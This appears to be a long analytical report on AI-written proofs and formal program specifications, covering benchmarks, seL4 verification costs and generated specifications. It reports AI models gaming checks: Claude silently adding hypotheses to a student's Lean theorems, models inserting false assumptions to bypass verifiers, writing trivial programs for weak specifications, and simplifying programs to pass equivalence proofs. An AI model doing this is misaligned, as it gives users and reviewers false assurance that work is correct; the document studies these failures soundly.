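In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took about three hours of computing by the standard of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers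 Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

About 42% of the main results had Lean formalizations at first. If each family has one main result, experts could check the other 216 or so only by reading. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could have problems. Within days it had withdrawn three manuscripts and revised fourteen. Together these are only 2.4% of the collection, but a few days is very little time to find errors in hundreds of research papers.

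The independent advisory group of mathematicians says its involvement does not validate OpenAI's results and that publication is only a first step towards human understanding, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, however, described the breakthroughs as confirmed by the group.

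For the formalized results, experts still have to check that each formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. If they want to use an intermediate lemma, they can read and cite the version that Lean checked, which is usually quicker than checking the written proof. Someone still has to read the written explanation and keep correcting it. OpenAI plans to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

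The 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof took a slower route, with its release held back for a committee of five physicists. Yang–Mills theories describe the forces between elementary particles, and the prize problem asks for a proof that a quantum version exists and has a property called a mass gap. Stating that in Lean would require defining a quantum field theory in four dimensions, for which mathematical physicists have proposed several sets of axioms. Deciding whether any of them captures the physics is a matter of validation. At an assumed half an hour per page, reading the whole proof would take each committee member about 570 hours. A Lean proof could spare them much of that reading, but only after they had agreed on what it should prove.

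## Can language models write program specifications that say what was meant?

Most programs have no agreed formal statement of what they should do, so someone has to write this specification before a machine can check the program. A program verifier usually also needs hints to find the proof. Language models now write both specifications and hints, but a mistake in a specification has very different consequences from a mistake in a hint. Binary search, a standard way to find an item in a sorted list, illustrates the difference.

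### Binary search in full

Suppose an array holds n numbers in increasing order, possibly with repeats, and a program has to find the number k in it. Positions count from 0. The specification has two parts:

- Precondition: the array is sorted, so no item is smaller than the one before it.
- Postcondition: either the program returns a position that holds k, or it returns −1 and k is nowhere in the array.

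The program keeps two markers, lo and hi, which start at 0 and n. While lo is less than hi, it compares k with the item at mid, the position halfway between them. If the item is less than k, it moves lo to mid + 1. Otherwise it moves hi to mid. When the markers meet, it returns lo if that position holds k, and −1 if not. With the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and k = 20, hi moves from 5 to 2 and then to 1, lo moves from 0 to 1, and the program returns 1.

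A verifier cannot try every possible array. It relies instead on a *loop invariant*, a condition that holds before and after every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that every item before position lo is less than k, and every item from position hi onwards is at least k. The verifier checks three things:

1. The invariant holds at the start. There are no items before position 0 or from position n onwards, so nothing can violate it.
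2. Each pass preserves it. If the item at mid is less than k, so is everything before it, because the array is sorted, and lo can safely move to mid + 1. If the item at mid is at least k, so is everything after it, and hi can move to mid.
3. At the end, it implies the postcondition. Once the markers meet, everything before lo is less than k and everything from lo onwards is at least k. If position lo holds k, the answer is right. If it doesn't, any item there is larger than k, and so is everything after it, so k is absent.

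The verifier also checks that the gap between the markers shrinks on every pass, so the loop must end. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete proof of this kind for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. The proof hints are much longer than the specification.

### Which mistakes the verifier catches

If a model writes a wrong invariant, such as "the item at lo is also less than k", step 1 fails for any array whose first item is k or more. An invariant that includes only "lo never exceeds hi" is true but too weak to pass step 3. In both cases the verifier rejects the proof and the model can try again. An invariant that passes all three steps is sufficient for the proof, however strange it looks, so nobody needs to read it.

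Suppose the user wanted the *first* position that holds k. The postcondition above doesn't require this. The program above happens to find the first position, but a common variant stops as soon as the middle item equals k. On the example array, the variant returns 2 when the user wanted 1. With a suitable invariant, the verifier will prove that the variant meets the postcondition on every sorted array. The variant can then ship with a valid proof, and nobody will discover the mistake until someone compares the postcondition with the request or a user gets a wrong answer.

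A precondition can require too little or too much. If the model leaves out the requirement that the array be sorted, the specification is too strong, because binary search would have to work on unsorted arrays. Step 2 then fails, which reveals the mistake. If the model requires each item to be strictly larger than the last, the specification is too weak, because the proof succeeds no matter what the program does on arrays with repeated items.

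Even mistakes that the verifier catches can take some expert time. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* that a successful proof is reliable evidence but a failed one is ambiguous, because the specification may be wrong or the prover may not be good enough. A model can keep retrying an impossible proof until a person works out why it fails.

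### When the model can change the theorem

Nobody needs to read the hints as long as the model can't change the specification while it looks for a proof. Otherwise, a model that has trouble proving the case with repeated items could add "no two items are equal" to the precondition and easily finish the proof.

*Autoformalizing Double Rounding*, a May 2026 blog post from the University of Washington's PLSE group, includes a student's account of a similar case. The student had submitted a paper on how computers round numbers and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to translate its definitions, theorems and proofs into Lean. The model seemed to finish most of the theorems quickly, but while double-checking the work, the student noticed that it had added hypotheses to some theorems.

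The student told the model to remove the extra hypotheses it had inserted. The model tried to derive them from the original ones, got stuck several times and then returned with a counterexample. The paper's definition of one rounding rule, "rounding to odd", had left some corner cases open. After the student fixed the definition, the model found another counterexample, for number formats with only one digit of precision. That theorem needed an extra hypothesis, though a weaker one than the model had first inserted.

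So there was some reason to add a hypothesis, but the model added it without flagging the change, which hid a flaw in the paper. Lean would have accepted the altered theorems. Proving all eight took nearly two workdays of prompting and over 5,000 lines of Lean. The student concluded that users need enough expertise to tell whether the definitions and statements are right.

A comparator would not have helped, because the model was writing the statements too and there was no trusted version to compare them with.

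### Writing proofs for a given specification

Models have become good at supplying invariants. The usual test is DafnyBench, a set of 782 Dafny programs with the proof hints removed. A model has to restore enough hints for the verifier to accept each program, without changing the specification. The best model managed 68% in June 2024. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) reported 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. *AxDafny* (June 2026) reports 725 of the 782, or 92.7%, for a system that uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, notes that DafnyBench does not test whether a model can repair a specification or work within a large codebase.

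*Vericoding* is harder, because the model gets only the specification and must write both the program and its proof. Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications for it. Their headline success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean are the shares of tasks solved by at least one of nine models, and the best single models did considerably worse. The headline rates also exclude about 4,000 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, which the researchers scored separately.

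| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues: any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Bursuc and colleagues: best single model | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| *AlgoVeri*: Gemini 3 Flash, up to 15 rounds of repair | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| *AlgoVeri*: GPT-5.3 Codex, up to 8 rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

*AlgoVeri* (February 2026) tests models on classical algorithms, including advanced data structures and graph problems. These are harder than many of the tasks in the earlier collection, so the benchmark's lower scores don't mean that models got worse. None of the scores covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so they probably understate what models can do now.

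A failed vericoding attempt mostly wastes computing time, but a successful one proves only that the program meets its specification. Bursuc and colleagues checked by hand the specifications for five random successes from each language and source. About 9% were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. When a specification was weak enough to allow a trivial program, models sometimes wrote one.

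Models also tried to bypass the verifier, for instance by adding false assumptions. The researchers' scripts searched for such tricks and stopped models from editing the specification. People can safely leave invariants unread only if a checker enforces rules like these.

### Testing a specification with wrong outputs

One can test whether a specification is too weak by checking how many wrong outputs it rejects. An easy way to get wrong outputs is to break a correct program on purpose, by changing an operator or deleting a line, and keep the cases where its output changes. Researchers call the broken programs *mutants*. Agarwal et al. recount that Endres et al. and Lahiri were already testing specifications on buggy programs in 2024, when researchers were mostly asking whether models could turn an English sentence into a usable postcondition.

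When the request is for the first position of k, the weaker postcondition accepts any position that holds k. One mutant stops at whichever match it finds first. For k = 20 in the example array, it returns 2, which is wrong, but the postcondition accepts it. Another mutant skips the final check and returns lo regardless of the value at that position. For k = 24, it returns 4, where the array holds 30, and the postcondition rejects this. The specification therefore rejects one of the two wrong outputs, and the one it accepts shows that it is missing the condition that no earlier position holds k.

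A specification that rejected everything would get a perfect score on this test, so it also has to accept correct outputs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests both. It has 189 programming tasks in Lean, each with a trusted specification, and the tasks have a median of 5 correct and 12 incorrect examples. One task is to remove the item at a given position from an array. Removing position 2 (counting from 0) from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give [1, 2, 4, 5]. The incorrect outputs include [1, 2, 4], which is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an item before the gap, and [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes one after it. Each violates a different clause of the trusted specification, so a model's specification that omits a clause will accept the corresponding output.

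On 51.0% of the tasks, the best model in May 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote specifications that were neither too weak nor too strong. It wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and successful proofs for only 3.6%. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the tests are still in use.

Testing only the postcondition can miss a faulty precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a specification by hand that accepted every correct output and rejected every incorrect one, but whose precondition admitted none of the inputs the program had to handle. Any program meets such a specification, because there is no input on which it has to do anything. Nair and colleagues don't claim that models often write such preconditions. To catch them, they separately score how many of the required inputs the precondition admits.

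The results also depend on where the wrong outputs come from. Yang and colleagues had six models write specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant, for 164 short Python problems, and tested them on ten wrong outputs per problem, taken from mutants. No specification that passed all the tests with correct outputs failed the tests with wrong ones. Yang and colleagues take this to suggest that specifications for simple programs tend to be precise once they accept all the right answers. But the test may have been too easy. A language model judged whether each specification accepted a wrong output, and the researchers required a proof only when the model judged that it did.

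Their scores are also hard to separate from the prover's ability. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 28.05% of its specifications through every stage. Experts also wrote and reviewed specifications, and the same prover could prove that these accepted all the correct outputs in only 30.49% of cases, so most of the shortfall may come from the prover.

Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by turning each specification into a program that can run on an example and return "accept" or "reject". They also have better wrong outputs. Their 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming competition site where contestants try to break one another's programs with difficult inputs. Each successful attack produces a wrong output from a program that somebody believed was right. They use inputs that Codeforces rejected as invalid to test the precondition.

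| Model | Accepts all valid inputs and correct outputs | Also rejects all invalid inputs and wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Nearly a quarter of GPT-5.3 Codex's specifications that looked right on the valid examples were too permissive. These tasks are harder than Yang and colleagues' short problems, which may explain some of the difference. But real programmers' mistakes are probably also a better test than random changes to an operator.

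The models often understood the task well enough to program it. Agarwal and colleagues found 187 problems suitable for comparison where GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a faulty specification, and it had solved 153 of them in Python. The model also did not reliably catch its own faulty specifications when asked to judge them, approving 49 of 191 that compiled but were wrong. Even if it had also approved every correct specification, about one in eight of its approvals would have been faulty specifications.

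Such tests save expert time when the wrong outputs already exist, as they do on Codeforces. For a new program, someone has to know which outputs are wrong before a test can include them. A mutant of the program helps only if the original is correct.

### Proving that code and specification agree

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEquivBench*, try to avoid relying on trusted specifications and examples. They have a model write both a program and its specification. They then use Dafny to try to prove that the program meets the specification, which is the usual check, and that the specification allows no other output.

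Suppose the program returns the larger of a and b, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. The program meets this requirement, so the first proof succeeds. For the second, Dafny must prove that any result that satisfies the postcondition equals the program's output. If a is 1 and b is 5, a result of 3 satisfies the postcondition, but the program returns 5. The second proof therefore fails, which shows that the postcondition should also require the result to be at least b.

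Few models could pass this test on new problems. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 75.8% of an older, simpler benchmark but none of the new problems, even with four attempts at each. GPT-5 had the highest success rate, but it produced a program and specification that Dafny could prove equivalent only 2.65% of the time. It often did so by writing a simplified program that didn't do what the user had asked.

The test can also reject good specifications. If the user would accept any position that holds k, the original binary search postcondition is exactly right. But the second proof fails, because the postcondition allows 1, 2 or 3 on the example array and the program returns only 1. To pass, the specification would have to rule out 2 and 3, which would make it too strong.

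The same caution applies to Zeng and colleagues' results on existing benchmarks. Only 43% of DafnyBench's programs passed, so many of the high proof scores on it may be for incomplete specifications, though its makers didn't design it to test completeness. Of 50 programs with expert-written specifications from another collection, 14 failed, and the researchers could repair only eight. One example swaps the first and last items of an array, and its specification doesn't state that the length stays the same. This omission looks harmless because Dafny arrays cannot change length.

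More importantly, the two proofs compare the program only with its specification. Suppose the user wants the first position of k, but the model misinterprets the request and writes a program that finds the last position and a postcondition that requires it. Both proofs succeed, but the result is wrong whenever k appears more than once. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second stage, a back-translation into English for the user to compare with the request. In their experiments, another model made this comparison in place of the user.

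### Specifications copied from faulty code

The specification and the code are especially likely to share a misunderstanding when a model writes the specification while looking at the code. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this with 1,403 C programs people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. They gave models the problem in English and the program, without saying whether the program was correct, and had them write a specification for Frama-C, a verifier for C. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail.

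Only about a quarter of the wrong programs got a specification that the researchers classed as faithful. Few of the 903 wrong programs passed verification (between 33 and 83, depending on the model), mostly because the verifier failed on nearly everything. The reasons they passed are more worrying, because 27 of GPT-5.5's 33 false passes came from specifications that copied the program's error, and only six from specifications that were too weak. The other two models also copied errors more often than they wrote weak specifications, though by smaller margins.

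Passing verification is still some evidence that a program is right. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 25.2% of the correct programs passed, compared with 3.7% of the wrong ones. Because most programs in this collection were wrong, about one in five of those that passed was faulty. If only 10% had been wrong, the same rates would leave fewer than 2% of the passing programs faulty. The models ran with extended reasoning turned off, which may have lowered all of these results.

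Specifications were easier to prove when the model was given only the program. GPT-5.5's specifications verified for 36.6% of the correct programs in that case, compared with 25.2% when it was also given the problem. In one problem, a diamond of cells grows at each step by adding every cell that touches its sides. The program computes the total directly as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the program, GPT-5.5 copied that formula into the postcondition, and the proof was immediate. When it was also given the problem, it described how the diamond grows, and the verifier could not prove that this leads to the formula.

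The copied postcondition cannot show whether the formula is right. If the programmer had written 2n(n + 1) + 1 by mistake, the model could have copied that instead, and the proof would have been just as easy. A team that judged specifications by how often they verify would favour the copied version.

Wang and colleagues had the model first work out the conditions from the English alone, then revise its specification using the verifier's feedback. Across the three models, this raised the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification from 25% to 29%. But GPT-5.5 did best after one round of revision and got worse with more. When a program is wrong, the verifier correctly rejects a faithful specification, so a model that keeps revising until the verifier accepts can end up with a specification that describes the bug.

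Deriving a specification from existing code can still be useful. It records what the code does now, so a later change in behaviour will show up. It can also reveal problems if the expert knows what the code should do. In 2026 an audit of a restaurant's payment software built a formal model of the code and found seven gaps in how it handled failures, such as a lost connection between the register and the payment processor. But the auditors checked the code against an emulator of the processor. A single query to the processor's test service showed that the real replies had a different format, so a series of recovery steps could never run. The emulator had not revealed this because it was based on the same misreading as the code.

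## Does reviewing a specification stay cheap as systems grow?

The specification for binary search is two lines long, and an expert can check it in a few minutes. An operating system or a payment system has far more behaviour to describe, so its specification is a long document. Someone has to write it, read it, check whether it matches what users need, and revise it when the system changes. If this work grows as fast as the code does, experts who read specifications instead of code will still have a long reading job.

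The best evidence comes from systems that people verified before language models could help. Proving those systems correct may take less work with AI, but somebody would still have to read their specifications.

### Half a line of specification for each line of code

Kleppmann's example, the seL4 microkernel, is the innermost part of an operating system. It controls which programs run and which memory each can use. Besides the 8,700 lines of C, its developers wrote an *abstract specification* in Isabelle, 4,900 lines that describe what each operation does for the programs that call it. That is 56 lines of specification for every 100 lines of code. The ratio falls to about 33 per 100 when both are written in Isabelle, because the developers' translation of the C code came to 15,000 lines.

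Writing the abstract specification took about four person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the proof. (The usual figure of 20 person-years includes nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse.) If AI writes the proof, the relevant comparison is with the work on the code. Designing, prototyping and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, including only two months to write the C.

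Other verified systems have similar ratios. The line counts below come from microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on the blog of Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers. The last two systems are unnamed in the post, and its count for seL4's code is slightly lower than the original.

| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Specification as a share of code |
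|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 58% |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 22% |
| SeKVM | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 45% |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 50% |
| Unnamed system in Rust | 500 | 600 | 5,000 | 120% |
| Another unnamed system in Rust | 4,600 | 2,300 | 11,000 | 50% |

Heiser warns that comparing proof sizes means little unless the specifications are equally complete, and the same is true of comparing these shares. CertiKOS's specification may be compact, or it may cover less.

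Suppose a system has s lines of specification per line of code. Reading the specification is faster than reading the code only if a line of specification takes less than 1/s times as long to read as a line of code. For seL4, s is 0.58, so a line of specification must take less than about 1.7 times as long. Isabelle formulas are dense and few engineers can read them, so a first reading of the specification might not save any time. The saving would come later, when someone rewrote the code without changing the specification.

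The ratio s also determines how the validation time V grows with system size. *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, a summary by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports a strong relationship between specification size and code size. If s stays near a half, a system ten times as large has a specification ten times as long, and V grows with it. By contrast, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line long, however long the proof is.

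Some programs can grow without needing a longer specification. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original C program does. Adding another optimization to the compiler doesn't make that claim longer. A reviewer also has to trust the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, but new optimizations don't make these longer either.

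### Short specifications leave things out

Leaving decisions open can keep a specification short. In seL4's abstract specification, the scheduler, which chooses the program to run next, takes only a few lines. It may pick any program that is ready to run, or it may run the idle thread, which does nothing. This is easy to review, but a scheduler that always chose the idle thread would satisfy the specification, and the computer would never do any work.

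A more detailed *executable specification* rules this out. It requires the scheduler to search through queues in order of priority, and the developers proved that the C code follows it. But this specification is 13,000 lines of Isabelle. An expert who only needs to know that one program cannot read another's memory can ignore the scheduling rules, but an expert who needs to know that a car's brake software gets processor time before its radio software must read some of them.

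Checking a short specification can also miss bugs if it describes the design rather than the code. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) examines ZooKeeper, software that coordinates groups of servers. In ZooKeeper's protocol, some actions happen in a single step. To run faster, the code splits such an action into several operations that can overlap with others. A specification of the protocol leaves out this overlap, so checking it cannot reveal the bugs that the overlap causes. The researchers found similar gaps between specification and code in several other projects, including MongoDB and etcd. Closing the gap means adding the optimizations to the specification, which makes it longer and more like the code.

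### Sixteen bugs in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by testing the systems with lost messages, duplicated messages and crashes.

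| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols for coordinating the servers | 0 | None |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a client program compared the wrong variable and always passed |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |
| "Shim layer" connecting the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A server deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |

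It is impressive that the researchers found no protocol bugs, because they searched for more than eight months and these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. When they sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they found 12 protocol bugs. Those systems are larger and have many more users, so the researchers caution against comparing the counts directly.

The other specification bug was in IronFleet. If a network delivers a request twice, the server should carry it out only once. Otherwise a single request to transfer money could move it twice. IronFleet's code filtered out duplicates, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the filter, and the program still passed verification.

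IronFleet's developers did not think this was a bug. They knew the specification left out duplicates, and as they understood *linearizability*, the standard property they had set out to prove, it did not include handling them. Fonseca and colleagues thought users would expect it to. *IronFleet* had called the specification "concise", but two groups of experts still disagreed about what it ought to guarantee. The developers responded by adding a comment to explain what the specification leaves out.

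Thirteen of the 16 bugs involve the specification if it includes the assumptions about a program's surroundings, as Fonseca and colleagues define it. Counting only the two bugs in the specifications themselves could make people's reviewing look better than it was. The other 11, the shim bugs, arose because the verified code relied on false assumptions. Verdi's server, for example, expected one read from the network to return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of it had arrived. Reading the assumptions carefully may not be enough to catch such errors, because the reader also has to know how networks and disks really behave.

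It is somewhat reassuring that the bugs were concentrated in the shim layer, the specification and the helper tools, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code each. The researchers' testing tools can detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool randomly disables parts of the program and looks for altered versions that still pass the verifier. It needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to find a change that disabled the duplicate filter and still passed. Computers can run those attempts unattended, but a person has to decide whether the lost behaviour mattered.

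CompCert has had bugs too. Fonseca and colleagues recount that an earlier study found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert. That is a small share, but both research teams concluded that verified software still needs testing.

### How well do people read formal specifications?

Specification researchers met at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, in September 2025. In the seminar report, *Specification Engineering*, Chechik, Kang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers understand little about what makes a specification correct or high-quality, or about how to validate one. The participants did not even agree on what counts as a specification.

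Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin tested how well software engineers understand logical formulas by giving 181 participants tasks based on 59 formulas and measuring their speed and accuracy. Using fewer negations and fewer logical operators were among the changes that helped most. For example, "it is not the case that the account is closed and the payment is not refused" means the same as "if the account is closed, the payment is refused", but most people will find the second version easier. Maoz and Shevrin also wrote a program that rewrites formulas into a more readable form, and a second experiment, with 57 people, provided strong evidence that it improved comprehension.

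This addresses only part of a reviewer's job. A reviewer can understand every formula in a specification and still not notice that one is missing. This happened to the experts who approved Lahiri's specification for finding the elements two lists share.

Showing people an example of what is wrong may help them less than expected. Alcino Cunha described a large study of students learning Alloy, a specification language whose software draws a counterexample when a student's answer is wrong. Of the kinds of hints tested, only pointing out the exact location of the error improved the students' immediate performance, and none improved how much they remembered. Experts may benefit more from counterexamples than students do, but a reviewer who must first work out which clause caused a counterexample still has a lot of work to do.

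Splitting a large specification into modules also involves a trade-off. In an exploratory study by Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert, participants who worked in modules planned more easily and debugged faster, while those who built up a specification step by step found it easier to validate as they went.

Pamela Zave, who has modelled the architecture of computer networks in Alloy, gave a rare figure for the work thorough validation takes. She reported that 62% of the code in her model is there only to validate it, or about 1.6 lines of validation for every line of the model itself. If seL4's 4,900-line abstract specification needed proportionally as much, it would require about 8,000 more lines, and the total would exceed the length of the C code. Networks and kernels differ too much for this to serve as an estimate, but counting only the specification's own lines can clearly understate the work.

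### The cost of changing a verified system

The seL4 developers recorded what it cost to update their proof when they changed the kernel.

| Change | Size of the change | Cost of re-verification |
|---|---|---|
| A system call that runs a short sequence of existing ones | One day to design and write | Less than one person-week |
| "Reply capabilities", single-use permissions to answer a message | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort |
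| Interrupts, memory page tables and separate address spaces | 12% of the existing prototype code modified and another 37% added | 1.5–2 person-years, or about 32% of the time already spent |

The number of lines in a change is a poor guide to the effort needed to re-verify the kernel. Reply capabilities were a small addition, but the kernel creates and deletes them as it runs, which broke rules about permissions that much of the proof relied on. Small optimizations that didn't affect the kernel's visible behaviour always took little effort to re-verify.

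AI could now do much of this work, because most of it is repairing proofs. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) reports that the proofs about seL4 and related components had grown to over 600,000 lines in total, and that verification cost about five times as much as good conventional engineering.

The specification also changed as the proof progressed. While proving that the executable specification implements the abstract one, the developers made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of the changes related to bugs in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. Later, verifying the C code uncovered 144 defects in it and led to more changes in the specifications, including 34 that added missing restrictions, such as maximum sizes.

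This partly answers the objection that people must find every error in a specification by reading, since trying to prove that code meets the specification exposes many of them. But if an AI system makes the repairs, someone has to check whether each change corrects the specification or weakens it to get a proof through. Claude weakened a specification in this way when it added hypotheses to a student's theorems about rounding. Reviewing the 300 changes to the abstract specification would take 75 hours, assuming 15 minutes each. That is manageable for a kernel that changes slowly, but a product whose rules change every week would need such reviews continually.

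### Reading less by adding a layer

Klein and colleagues describe how the seL4 team also proved shorter security properties about the abstract specification, to avoid relying on that specification alone. One, *integrity*, means that a program cannot change data without permission to write to it. Another, *confidentiality*, means that a program cannot read or infer what is in another's memory without permission. Because the code provably follows the abstract specification, these properties also hold for the code.

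An expert who cares only about integrity doesn't need to read the whole 4,900-line specification, because it is only an intermediate step in the proof. The expert still has to read the definition of integrity and the definitions it depends on, including how the kernel represents memory and permissions, as well as the proof's assumptions. For example, the seL4 proofs do not model the processor's caches or the start-up process, and they do not rule out leaks through the timing of operations.

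A short property also permits a lot of bad behaviour. For example, a kernel that refused to do anything would satisfy a rule against changing data without permission. People who write software for seL4 need to know what each system call does, and those details are in the long specification. Adding a short property on top of it reduces the reading for people who need only that guarantee, but not for those who need to know everything the system does.

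Experts can also test a high-level property on the finished system. Boeing used seL4 in an autonomous helicopter to separate critical flight software from an ordinary Linux system. In a US defence research programme, professional attackers received full control of the Linux part but could not affect the rest of the system, although they had successfully attacked earlier versions of the programme's vehicles. Klein and colleagues say this suggests their assumptions were realistic, though it does not prove security.

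### Specifications that run, and specifications to share

People who can't read formulas may still be able to recognize a wrong result, and an executable specification lets them run examples to look for one. Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone (2009), in *Experience Report*, describe how the seL4 team wrote theirs in Haskell, a programming language close enough to mathematics that a tool could translate it into Isabelle. The team estimated that writing the Haskell version first saved money on the kernel even without counting the proof.

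Running examples, like any testing, checks only the cases someone tries. An executable specification also has to settle every detail. The abstract scheduler can pick any program that is ready, but an executable version has to pick a particular one. If a reviewer then treats that choice as a requirement, the specification becomes stricter than intended.

Sharing a specification can also reduce the work for each project. In the formula for checking costs, W and V are much easier to justify if thousands of projects use the same specification. *It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, calls specification the "Achilles' heel" of formal verification and proposes a common set of "big specifications" for things that most software depends on, such as processors, databases and cryptographic libraries. It estimates that 8 to 10 of them would take 100 to 120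 person-years. That is 10 to 15 person-years each, far more than any single project would want to spend on a database specification. Divided among a thousand projects, the whole set would take about six weeks of one person's time per project.

This estimate is informed opinion, and it covers developing the core set, not maintaining it for decades. The standards would keep changing, and a mistake in a shared specification would affect every project that relied on it. But more people would have a reason to look for mistakes, as they did with Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Sharing works less well for the rules that make one company's software different from another's. For example, a payroll department using a verified database would still have to check that it had specified overtime correctly.

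### One generator for 1,276 specifications

A more ambitious way to share the work of writing and reviewing specifications is to write a program that generates them. In February 2026 Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* presented a translation of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof, from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. The book contains 1,276 definitions and statements, over 90% of which depend on earlier ones. Working by hand, the company would have had to write and review a specification for each. It instead wrote one definition of a correct translation, which a program called rocq-dove uses to generate specifications for any Rocq source.

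For each statement, the system works as follows:

1. The generator reads the Rocq source and produces a theorem that any correct translation must satisfy, which is that the translation is equivalent to the source.
2. An AI model writes the translation in Lean.
3. An existing tool converts the Lean back into Rocq, so that both versions are in the same language.
4. The model writes a proof in Rocq that the two versions are equivalent.
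5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the generated theorem, and that it doesn't rely on extra assumptions.

If the check fails, the model revises its translation or its proof. This differs from a round trip through English because a fixed program does the conversion in step 3, and the final comparison is with the original source. If the model dropped a condition in step 2, it would still be missing after step 3, so the proof in step 4 should fail.

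Models translated 1,237 statements (97%) without help. People solved six very hard ones in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the remaining 33, which depended on those six. The result is about 25,000 lines of Lean code with 215,000 lines of proof. Nobody has to read the code or the proof to know that the result meets the definition of equivalence.

Theorem Labs reports a speed-up of over 350 times on the verification work, comparing the 15 hours with an estimate that the proofs would have taken people 2.5 years. The estimate is based on earlier projects that verified a median of 2,558 lines of code per person-year. The company says it applied this rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, but that would give 84 years. Applying it to the 6,000 lines of Rocq source gives about 2.3 years, which is close to the stated 2.5 and makes more sense because the rate is for lines of code, not proof.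 The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements and exclude the time spent building the generator and the grader, which the company doesn't give.

The company also claims that human oversight stays constant as the number of tasks grows. That seems right for writing and reviewing the specification, since a second textbook would need no new definition of equivalence. Human effort on proofs was not quite constant. It took 15 hours, an average of 42 seconds per statement, and a larger project would probably contain more hard cases. Better models could reduce that time to zero, but they alone would not remove the need to review 1,276 specifications if each statement had its own.

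The check relies on a single definition being right, and the obvious version was too weak. Two types of data normally count as equivalent if one can convert each into the other and back without losing anything. Applied to logical statements, this rule makes all true statements equivalent, so "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". The company therefore requires the parts of a statement to match as well as the whole. The grader also has to block translations that introduce a contradiction, because a contradiction can be used to prove any translation correct. If the Rocq source assumes the properties of the real numbers without defining them, a model could create a contradiction by defining the real numbers as an empty set and keeping the assumptions.

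An expert has to find each such loophole only once, because closing it fixes the specification for every statement, but a loophole the expert misses also affects every statement. Validating the generator is therefore a much better use of money than validating any one specification.

Translation suits this method because the source program already serves as the specification, so people only have to define what it means for two programs to do the same thing. In CompCert, likewise, each C program is the specification for the machine code compiled from it. Theorem Labs expects the approach to also work for optimizing and reorganizing code. The company argues that much of the work on new features in complex software consists of transforming existing features without changing their meaning, and that the new specification therefore follows easily from the old one.

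The old program may serve as the specification for a change that makes a search faster or spreads it over several processors, but not for one that alters what the program is for. A company that uses a verified translator to move its payroll system to a new language will keep its old tax rules exactly, including any mistakes. When the tax law changes, the old program is no longer the right specification, and someone has to write the new rule and check that it matches the law.

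## How reliable are tests as judges of correct code?

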